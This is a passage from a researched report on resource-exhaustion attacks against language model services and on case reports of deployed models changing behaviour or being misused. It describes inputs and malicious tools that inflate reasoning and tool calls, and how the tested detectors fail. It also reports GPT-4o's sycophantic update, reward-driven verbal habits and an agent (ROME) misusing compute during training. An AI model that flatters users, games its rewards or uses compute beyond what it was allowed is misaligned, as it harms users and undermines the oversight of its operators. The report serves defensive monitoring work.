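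Li and colleagues repeated the test with shorter output limits. A limit of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, the server still slowed down noticeably at 256, and only a limit of 128 kept it stable. They conclude that output limits are impractical as a defence. But ten 256-token responses a minute come to only about 43 tokens a second. A server that slows down at that rate has very little capacity, so the result is a poor guide to the limit a commercial service would need.

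**ReasoningBomb.** Liu and colleagues tested seven open models and three commercial ones. The table gives the average number of reasoning and answer tokens for short factual questions, problems from a mathematics contest, and the set of hostile requests with the largest overall effect.

| Model | Factual questions | Contest mathematics | Hostile requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
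| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| Average of all ten models | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

The hostile requests used 16 times as many tokens as factual questions but only 1.6 times as many as contest problems. The shop could safely treat a 10,000-token response as suspicious, since hardly any question about a parcel needs one. The same alert would cause frequent false alarms for a mathematics tutor.

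Liu and colleagues also tried to detect the hostile requests on Qwen3-32B, one of the open models. They combined a filter for improbable wording with GPT-4o, which judged whether an input seemed designed to cause excessive reasoning. Together these flagged 0.2% of the hostile inputs. When GPT-4o instead read the first 2,000 tokens of each response, it flagged 1.3% of responses to hostile inputs and 1.1% of responses to contest problems, barely better than flagging responses at random.

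To measure the effect on other users, they simulated a server on which one request in ten was hostile.

| Longest response allowed | Computing time taken by hostile requests | Fall in ordinary requests served per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 4K tokens | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| 8K tokens | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16K tokens | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32K tokens | 64.3% | 49.8% |

With the 32K limit, hostile requests took 20.7% of the computing time even when they made up only 1% of the traffic. The simulation probably overstates the harm to a typical service, because it processed requests one at a time, whereas commercial servers process many together, and because its ordinary requests were all short factual questions. Part of the fall also comes from the design, in which each hostile request replaced an ordinary one. Based on the average response lengths for Qwen3-32B, hostile requests making up 10% of the traffic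 would generate 66% of the tokens if all the other requests were factual questions, but only 17% if they were contest problems.

*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these experiments, produced its largest increase on a small model. On primary-school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 went from an average of 424 tokens to 13,346, or 31.5 times as many, and took 105 seconds instead of five. The increase was about eightfold for gpt-oss-20b and just over threefold for QwQ-32b.

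Inputs developed on small models had less effect on commercial ones. They made OpenAI's o3 produce 1.9 to 2.7 times as much output as usual on three sets of problems. When Miao, Cao and colleagues targeted the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro directly, its output rose about twelvefold on the primary-school problems but only 2.6- to 3.2-fold on three harder sets, where ordinary answers were already long.

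They also ran the 7-billion-parameter model as a simulated service on one data-centre processor for 50 minutes, with hostile requests making up a tenth of the traffic. The number of requests in progress rose from 2.2 to 17.4, and output slowed from 79 tokens a second to 60. But the wait for the first token rose only from 22 to 40 milliseconds, which no user would notice, and the server still had more than 80% of its cache memory free. The main damage in this test was wasted computation, which an operator who monitored only the delay to the first token could easily have missed.

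### When the cost is in the tool calls

Limiting the length of each response doesn't limit an agent's total cost, because the agent can produce any number of short responses. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) staged attacks in which a malicious tool kept six models making further tool calls. A single user request led to more than 60,000 tokens and cost up to 658 times the normal amount. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560. The user still received a correct answer, and standard filters on prompts and outputs seldom detected the attacks.

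For the shop, this means adding up the tokens from every model call made for a customer's request. With a limit of 4,000 tokens per response, an agent that takes 50 turns can still write 200,000 tokens, and it also has to reread the conversation on each turn. The trace described earlier contains the data for this total. A guardrail that is itself a language model also uses computation at every check, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues point out in *From Shield to Target* (2026), so operators need to meter it as well.

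### How much the cost of normal agent runs varies

Any limit on an agent's token use has to allow for large differences between ordinary runs. Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt 500 programming problems four times each. For a given model and problem, the longest run typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, but in extreme cases it used 30 times as many. Experts' estimates of how long a problem would take didn't help much in predicting token use. Nearly 7% of the problems they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

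Smékal varied the instructions given to a single model, Kimi K3, in 2,700 runs on five programming tasks. When nothing changed between runs, costs typically varied by a factor of 1.34 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). Three standard deviations is a factor of 2.4, so if the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve, an alert set at 2.4 times the typical cost would fire for about one normal run in 740.

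That narrow limit works only if the operator has a baseline for the same task at the same settings. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the average cost from $0.12 to $0.56, so an alert calibrated at low effort would fire for most runs at maximum effort. Cutting the instructions to a bare description of the problem raised costs by 30% on average, and by 115% on one task. Cost also depends on the software around the model, and *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* reports a 2.5-fold difference in the cost of a finished feature between agent programs that used the same model.

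*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) warns that a 10% difference in tokens on a single task may be noise. Operators also can't easily take a baseline for coding agents from published traffic records. Most of these records come from chats and code completion, as *TraceLab* (2026) points out, and don't show the long sessions and repeated tool calls of coding agents.

Bai and colleagues found that repeated work on the same files is a useful sign of waste. In the more expensive runs on a given problem, agents opened and edited the same files far more often, and the extra spending brought little or no gain in accuracy. But repetition is also common in normal work. In several of the costlier models, about half of all file actions repeated an earlier action on the same file. An alert on repeated steps would therefore need a separate baseline for each model.

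### Comparing limits and detectors

Miao, Cao and colleagues tested more countermeasures than anyone else, on the same simulated service. The attacker had 20 accounts, and 200 other accounts sent light, ordinary traffic. The last column lists the likely drawbacks for legitimate users, which the experiment did not measure.

| Countermeasure | Rule | Requests in progress | Likely harm to long tasks |
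|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 2.2 | None |
| Attack without countermeasures | None | 17.4 | Slower responses |
| Rate limit | 20 requests and 10,000 tokens a minute per user | 16.4 | Delays heavy users |
| Output cap | 8,192 tokens per response | 6.2 | Cuts off long answers |
| Spending cap | About 100,000 output tokens per account | 13.2 with one hostile account, 15.6 with many | Stops heavy users |
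| Account throttling | Temporary restriction after long responses | 10.2 with one hostile account, 14.3 with many | Restricts users who need several long answers |
| Input filter | Rejects improbable wording | 11.0 | May reject unusual but honest requests |
| Loop detector | Looks for repeated text | 9.1 | May flag tables or code |
| Reasoning judge | A model looks for excessive reasoning | 6.2 | May flag difficult problems |
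| Early termination | Stops a response that shows signs of overthinking | 26.0 | Cuts off careful reasoning |

The ranking is less reliable than it looks in the table. The loop detector fired only ten times and led to bans for three accounts, yet the number of requests in progress fell by almost half. Early termination apparently did worse than doing nothing. A usage cap of 100,000 tokens should stop a single hostile account after about ten requests, out of roughly 100 in the whole test, but the load hardly fell. The results have no margins of error, and chance differences between runs may explain some of the unexpected ones.

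**Output caps** have the best support, because Liu and colleagues also found that a lower cap greatly reduced the share of computing time lost to hostile requests. A cap sets a firm limit on the damage from any one response, but it also prevents the model from finishing some legitimate work. In Liu and colleagues' tests, contest problems took an average of 11,926 tokens, so a cap of 8,192 would cut off many answers. The shop could use a cap of 4,000 tokens without much loss, and a service with more varied customers could set a separate cap for each task.

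**Per-account budgets** allow an occasional long answer, so they disrupt legitimate users less. They are weak against an attacker with many accounts, as in the shop's example. In the Chatter test, 100 hostile requests were spread over 20 accounts, or about five each. At 10,000 to 15,000 tokens per request, each account would use 50,000 to 75,000 tokens and never reach its cap. Budgets are still useful against a single stolen key or a runaway program, since neither usually involves many accounts.

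**Loop limits** restrict the number of steps or total tokens an agent can use on a task. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off in runs that used more compute, which suggests that a generous limit would prevent few successes. But they didn't test this by stopping runs early, and a difficult task may need many steps. Pausing at the limit to ask a person whether to continue would do less harm than discarding the work.

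Detectors of repeated text address only some of these cases. Li and colleagues tested one on a larger server running a 70-billion-parameter model. The service collapsed after a few dozen hostile requests, and the detector slowed all responses from the start because it had to check each one. A scheduler that let each request generate 1,024 tokens and then sent it to the back of the queue worked better. It kept the service running against a single attacker, but it repeatedly interrupted long legitimate tasks, and several attackers at once could still fill the queue.

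Input filters gave inconsistent results. The one in the Chatter test reduced the load by about a third, while those in the ReasoningBomb test missed nearly every attack. A filter that worked against older attacks may therefore fail against new ones. The reasoning judge in the Chatter test missed up to 65.6% of the hostile responses. It also checked only finished responses, which had already used 10,000 to 15,000 tokens each. Checking the token count during generation avoids this delay and takes almost no computation.

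**Length prediction** could help an operator choose a budget before a task begins. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate response length from the model's internal state after it reads a prompt. Given two new prompts, the network identified which would produce the longer response 71% of the time. That is too inaccurate to justify blocking anyone, and the evaluation excluded responses that reached the maximum length, which are the ones an operator most wants to predict. The method needs access to the model's internal state, so only someone who runs the model can use it.

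Models are poor at predicting how many tokens they will use on agent tasks. Bai and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.39 between predicted and actual token use, and all the models underestimated. Smékal got better predictions from a trial run costing 11 cents. When the same task was run with other instructions and effort settings, the predicted cost had a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without the trial. A budget of 1.9 times the prediction would have been enough for 90% of the settings. A trial run is practical for a task that a company runs every day, but Smékal tested the method on only five tasks and one model.

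### From test servers to commercial services

Liu and colleagues measured the increases in output length directly on three commercial models, Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The size of the increase varies too much to predict for another model. Li and colleagues found that inputs developed for one model mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models, but remained effective on models trained on the same examples. An operator who changes models therefore can't assume that old attack results still apply.

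None of these experiments overloaded a large commercial service. Li and colleagues ran their load tests on university machines and, for ethical reasons, sent only a small number of trial queries to large commercial services. Large providers have far more capacity than those machines. Li and colleagues list 88.8 billion tokens of weekly use for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, an average of 8.8 million a minute, though this figure probably covers only the routing service they used. An account producing 200,000 tokens a minute, as in the earlier example, would add about 2% to that, so an attacker would need many accounts to cause the congestion seen on a test server. The experimental conditions are much closer to those of a company that runs its own model on one or two machines.

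A denial-of-wallet attack doesn't depend on the provider's capacity. The shop pays the same for 4 million unwanted tokens whether its provider has ten processors or a million, and a larger provider can generate them faster. The measured increases in tokens therefore indicate a customer's financial risk better than the load tests indicate the risk of an outage.

The experiments provide much less evidence about false alarms. Liu and colleagues checked their detectors on two sets of benchmark questions, and the ordinary traffic in the Chatter test was deliberately light. Real customers also paste in long documents, run large jobs at the end of the month and leave agents working overnight. Nixon and colleagues have published their full year of traffic records, so researchers could add staged surges to real traffic and count how often each alert fires on ordinary accounts.

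## Case reports of output changes in deployed models

A company that alters a deployed model by accident has to work out afterwards what changed and when, usually from complaints and logs. A few companies have published what they found, including how long the faults lasted and who noticed them. Some faults reduced quality by making answers less accurate or less useful, while others affected safety by making answers more likely to hurt someone. The two kinds need different signals, such as a coding benchmark to detect bad code and a toxicity classifier to detect abuse.

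### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence. It compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, on the same questions from eight sets of tasks, with the temperature set close to zero to reduce random variation in the answers.

| Test of GPT-4 | March | June |
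|---|---|---|
| Correctly said whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code ran exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Code ran after removal of any added text | 52% | 70% |
| Answered sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% |

GPT-3.5's accuracy on prime number questions rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On an opinion survey, 27% of its answers changed between March and June. Chance explains little of that change, because when the researchers ran each version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed between runs for one version and 7.0% for the other.

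Many readers of the study concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, objected that a model can stop displaying an ability in response to a particular prompt without losing it. In the first version of the study, every number in the prime test was prime. The critics tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They also noted that the code test penalised the June version for adding text around its code, even when the code was correct.

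The table gives figures from the revised study, which answers part of this criticism by including the code results without the added text and making half of its 1,000 numbers composite. But the researchers drew the composite numbers at random, and about two thirds of such numbers are even or end in 5. Calling those numbers composite and all the others prime would give a score of about 84%, the same as GPT-4's in March. The critics had left out numbers with small factors, which may be why they saw no sign of real arithmetic. The drop to 51.1% is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's habits in answering changed, but weak evidence that it lost an ability to identify primes.

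A change in output format can still break a product. A program that ran GPT-4's code without cleaning it up would have failed about half the time before the change and nine times in ten after it. The critics accepted this point, and OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that performance might get worse on some tasks, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Monitoring reply length would have revealed the change in the prime number test, because GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to four.

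### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please, which was a safety problem as well as an annoyance. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for encouragement and received it.

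Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was therefore in use for up to five days. The behaviour may have started earlier, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" in a post quoted by Fortune. An operator who compares each version only with the previous one can miss a tendency that grows a little with every update. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of people affected, but the company said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

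Before the release, automated tests of the model's ability and behaviour had generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model disliked the change in tone and style, and some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these doubts because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

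The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it used the same kind of rating as the model's training. Training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would also do well in the test, so a good result could not rule out flattery. The testers' impressions were vague but did not depend on those ratings.

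After the release, OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday the problem was clear. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether a metric or user complaints revealed the problem first. Because flattery is polite, a toxicity classifier would probably not have helped much.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. The improvements it listed did not include alerts on live output.

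### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments on the social network X, where it replies publicly to users. The update that xAI blames went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed in place for 16 hours, until the company disabled the replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, which puts the end at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. In a statement from Grok's account, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the team said it "observed undesired responses" that morning and began investigating immediately. If the team meant the morning in California, xAI took at most 13 hours to notice the problem and at least three more to stop the posts.

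According to xAI, the update mistakenly restored old instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. As a result, Grok reinforced hate speech already in a conversation. The fact-checking site PolitiFact describes another possible cause. Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Both changes may have contributed, in which case the problem began before the 16-hour period xAI reported.

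Grok was copying the tone of other people's posts, so a fixed set of polite test prompts could have missed the fault. The share of its live replies that a classifier flagged would have been a better signal. Classifiers recognise explicit antisemitism more easily than flattery, and xAI could have scored every reply without reading private conversations.

Users seem to have noticed Grok's offensive posts before xAI did. In Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI says it has acted "since being made aware of the content" and thanks the millions of people on X for helping it identify problems. These accounts don't include the number of offensive posts or how many people read them.

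xAI had already promised tighter controls after May 2025, when Grok's output included Holocaust denial and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompts. US lawmakers asked in their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) what checks xAI had introduced since then and whether tests before the May and July updates had given any warning. Reviewing edits to the prompt might not have prevented the July incident if the old instructions returned through a change to other code.

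Afterwards, xAI removed the old code, published the system prompt and said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts. xAI could also count the posts that this guardrail blocks to learn whether Grok was getting worse.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems lowered the quality of answers from its Claude models. The table is based on Anthropic's engineering report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

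| Fault | Effect | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August to 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler fault | The most probable next token sometimes disappeared from the choices | Late August to 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

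How large the routing fault seems depends on whether one counts requests or users. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a few users got a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong.

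A benchmark is unlikely to detect a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of test questions right, and wrong routing cuts this to 60%. The overall score would fall by 0.16 percentage points, and by the formula given earlier for comparing two periods, detecting that drop would take about 980,000 questions from each period. With 16% of requests affected, the score would fall by 3.2 points and about 2,600 questions from each period would be enough. Both figures assume that the test questions take the same route as customers' requests, so a benchmark run on a separate test server would miss the fault.

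Anthropic gives further reasons why its evaluations missed the problems. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer can still be right. The compiler fault was intermittent and depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this fault until engineers removed the workaround the following August, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

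Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't freely search bad answers for a pattern or reproduce a fault from the original request. User complaints were a poor substitute because the three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms.

Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's change in load balancing. A chart of complaints that also marked every infrastructure change, however routine, would have made the shared timing easier to notice.

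Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and committing to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also promised tools for investigating user feedback without compromising privacy. Unexpected characters are much easier to detect than a slight fall in quality, and Anthropic now checks for them before a release.

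### The decline of Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code got worse again the following spring, this time because of changes to the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three of them:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of reasoning could make the program appear frozen. It reversed the decision on 7 April.
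- On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had taken earlier steps. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction to write shorter replies. This made the code worse, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

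The problems spanned 47 days, with a six-day gap between the second and third. Anthropic doesn't say how many users were affected, but says the problems didn't affect its API. Symptoms varied with when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that security professionals had warned of dangerously poor code. If a coding tool gets worse, it can therefore cause a safety problem later, when somebody runs the code.

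Anthropic's tests failed differently for each change. They did detect a slight loss of intelligence at medium effort, which the company accepted in return for faster answers, but users valued the lost quality more than Anthropic had expected.

The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Several weeks of testing had found no decline from the instruction about shorter replies, but one evaluation in a broader set run during the investigation showed a 3% drop.

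The reasoning bug affected resource use. Deleting the reasoning changed the text sent to the model, so the model had to reprocess input that should have been reused from the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. One of the signals in Zhang and colleagues' scheme is the share of requests served from the cache. If Anthropic had calculated this share separately for sessions resumed after a long break, it might have revealed the fault, which quality tests missed.

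Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the problems because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. It has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. After the 2025 faults, it had concentrated on the systems that run the model, and in 2026 it could immediately confirm that those were working, but the new faults were in a part of the product that those checks didn't cover.

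### Later changes in tone and unsafe images

The best-measured recent change in a deployed model's output was mostly harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. After users complained that the model was overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. The increase didn't look alarming at the time, but it grew with later models.

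OpenAI found its first clue to the cause by dividing the traffic into groups. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, making the word about 78 times as frequent in those responses as in others. OpenAI found that a reward used to train this personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, and that the behaviour had spread to the model's other answers. It removed the reward and built new tools for auditing behaviour, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so it showed the same behaviour.

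In August 2026, users noticed ChatGPT swearing. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* describes a chat about a television series in which the writer said "God damn" and the chatbot replied with something stronger. The writer's colleagues and people on Reddit had seen similar replies. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift* reports that the increase roughly coincided with a switch to a newer model, and mentions an expletive in a recipe for spring onions. These reports are anecdotes and don't measure how often the chatbot swore. Toxicity classifiers often react to swear words, so the rate of flagged answers would probably have gone up, but an operator would have needed people to read the answers to learn whether any were abusive.

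Grok caused much more serious harm after 29 December 2025, when X offered its users a feature for altering photographs of real people. Many used it to make people appear undressed or in sexual poses. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports around 3 million sexualised images by 9 January, including 23,000 that probably depict minors. The estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. With the help of AI, the group classed 65% of a sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

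This followed the launch of a feature, so it was not drift in an existing model. Detecting it didn't require a sensitive statistical test either, because if 65% of images were sexualised, the chance of finding none in a random sample of ten was about 0.003%. Users exposed the problem within days, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that xAI was still silent on 2 January. According to Newswav, the company limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and restricted the undressing of real people on 14 January. The delay after the problem became public was a failure to respond, which a better detector would not have fixed.

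### Changes that outside researchers noticed

Models can also become safer without notice, which still makes an operator's baseline out of date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied 20-turn conversations in which another model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories or showing signs of psychosis. It compared GPT-5 results from early October 2025 with those from an earlier project in mid-August, which used the same 14 opening prompts and API model name. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing delusions was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back, but by October the ratio had reversed.

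GPT-4o behaved about the same on both dates, so a difference in test procedure is an unlikely explanation. But 14 conversations are a small sample, and Kaplan notes that neither this study nor similar ones report the smallest change they could have detected. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the ChatGPT interface, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. An operator who tests only through an API may therefore measure behavior that the public doesn't see.

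Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed in a similar direction. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things. On some of the most extreme topics, including physical violence, the version released in June 2025 tried to do this about 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions. The available version changed twice while the researchers were designing their test.

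### Why public cases can't give a detection rate

In nearly all of these cases, users or outsiders played a large part in finding the problem. Failures that users notice become public through their complaints, while a company that catches a bad update within minutes has little reason to write about it, so these cases do not show that alerts seldom work.

Suppose a company makes 50 damaging changes in a year. Its alerts catch 45 of them before anyone outside notices, and users discover the other five. The public learns only of those five, although the alerts caught 90% of the damaging changes. A company with no alerts that made only five damaging changes would have the same public record.

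The selection of cases can also make monitoring look better than it is. People readily notice swearing, flattery and Thai characters in an English answer, but few would notice slightly worse medical advice. Faults that neither users nor staff detect never become cases. The companies write most of the detailed accounts, often under public pressure, and decide what to include.

After the release of GPT-5 in summer 2025, OpenAI employees kept finding dangerous answers to questions about poisons and biological weapons, and the company suspended the accounts involved. Such incidents usually stay private, but this one became public about a year later through a Wall Street Journal report, which The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises. OpenAI had no legal duty to report the incidents to the authorities and didn't do so. The company detected at least some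 of the dangerous answers itself, but it is unclear from the summary whether it found them through an alert or a manual review.

### The cases compared

The durations below are minimum estimates wherever the companies' accounts leave the starting date in doubt.

| Case | Kind of change | Duration | Known reach | Signals that existed or could have helped | Who noticed first | What the company added |
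|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Safety and quality: flattery, support for harmful impulses | Up to 5 days | Not stated; ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users | Testers' impressions, user feedback | Some testers before release; unclear afterwards | Sycophancy tests, power to block a release over behaviour |
| Grok, July 2025 | Safety: antisemitic posts | 16 hours | Not stated; the posts were public | Flagged rate on public posts | Apparently users | Filter before posting, published system prompt |
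| Claude, August and September 2025 | Quality: wrong routing, corrupted text, compiler fault | More than 5 weeks | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour | Complaints, server type, unexpected characters | Users | Continuous tests on live systems, character checks |
| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Quality: less reasoning, lost reasoning, shorter replies | 47 days, with a 6-day gap | Not stated | Complaints, cache use | Users | Tests of every prompt change, gradual releases |
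| ChatGPT's goblins, from November 2025 | Style: a verbal habit | At least 5 months | Not stated | Word counts for each personality | Users and a safety researcher | Tools for auditing behaviour |
| Grok's images, from December 2025 | Safety: sexualised images of real people | 11 days to the first restriction | About 3 million images | A small random sample | Users | Limits on access and editing; no new monitoring reported |

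## Case reports of stolen or runaway compute

Users complain when a model's answers get worse, but people using someone else's account have no reason to report the compute they use. Abnormal compute use has to be discovered in another way, such as through a bill, a security alert or an investigation by the company that provides the model.

### Stolen keys and the Storm-2139 case

The security company Sysdig coined the term **LLMjacking** for illegally accessing a language model, most often with stolen cloud credentials (*The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*). The model answers the thief normally because the credentials are valid. The requests appear in the logs under the victim's name, and the victim is billed for them.

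According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited content on its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. The investigation that followed revealed that the keys were stolen. Microsoft alleges that a group it calls Storm-2139 stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and used them to make thousands of harmful images, some of them sexual images of celebrities. These are allegations, not a court's findings. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected keys that customers had exposed in public places and resold the access.

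The first signal was therefore the content of the images rather than the cost of making them. Microsoft's classifiers score prompts and outputs for harm, and other software tracks how often and how severely each customer's traffic is flagged. Employees may then review the flagged material, and if they confirm serious abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. Microsoft keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for this, except for customers with permission to switch the monitoring off.

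Monitoring content can't detect a thief who requests nothing prohibited. Microsoft lists seven unnamed people as users of the stolen access, and three of them don't appear to have made any prohibited content. To detect those three, a customer would have needed an alert on unusual use of its key, such as a request from an unfamiliar network or the first image from an account that had only generated text.

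It isn't known how long the thefts lasted before July 2024, so nobody can calculate the detection delay. The size of the loss is almost as unclear. Microsoft says that its costs and the value of the stolen services each exceeded $5,000, which is the minimum for a claim under the computer fraud law it cites. But it also reproduces an emailed tip about a service with over 3,500 users that was potentially stealing millions. The tip is weak evidence, because Microsoft says that some of the emails its lawyers received came from suspected members trying to blame one another.

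### Large and small thefts

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes an earlier case, discovered by Sysdig, in which attackers broke into a system running an outdated version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and stole cloud credentials. They tried to reach ten cloud-hosted model services, intending to sell the access. An account that has used at most one language model should rarely contact several such services in a short time. The owner could detect such activity from ordinary cloud access logs, without reading prompts or waiting for a bill.

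Sysdig counted ten times as many model requests from such attacks by July 2024, according to CyberInsider. Most of the prompts were for role-play, and they were mainly in English, followed by Korean and other languages including Russian and German. The shop might notice Korean role-play among questions about parcels, but only if it records prompts or at least their language and subject.

The headline of the same CyberInsider article gives a cost of more than $100,000 a day. The estimate comes from Sysdig, which sells products that detect such attacks, and it's a poor guide to the typical loss. At the shop's price of $10 per million output tokens, a thief would have to generate 10 billion tokens a day to reach that cost, or 125 times the chatbot's normal output.

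An attack of that size is also the easiest to detect. It costs about $69 a minute, while the shop normally spends $33 an hour. An alert on hourly spending above $100 would fire within two minutes if the cost data were up to date. If the data arrived eight hours late, the shop would lose about $33,000 before the alert fired. The provider usually returns token counts with each response, so an operator can multiply them by the price instead of waiting for the cost data.

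Small thefts can last much longer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. They stole several AI API keys in attacks on software vendors and used one for about three weeks, breaking into a French retail chain, probing another company and continuing an attack on a nonprofit.

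Suppose a thief added $40 a day to the shop's $800 bill. That is the same increase as in the earlier example of 200 hostile requests, so the three-standard-deviation rule would probably miss a three-week theft, while a CUSUM would typically detect it about halfway through. An undetected theft would cost the shop only $840 over the three weeks, but the organisations the thief attacked could lose far more. The size of the bill is therefore a bad measure of how urgent an alert is.

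Checking where requests come from could be much faster. The shop's chatbot calls its model only from the shop's own servers, so a single successful request from anywhere else justifies an alert. This is harder when outside vendors also hold the key, because their legitimate requests come from other networks. Giving each vendor a separate key would let the shop set a baseline for each one and see which key had leaked.

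### The ROME agent and cryptocurrency mining

An agent can also misuse compute with no thief involved. In *Let It Flow* (2025), a team linked to Alibaba describes a case involving ROME, an agent it developed. The misuse happened during training, not while customers were using ROME. The team was training ROME with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards.

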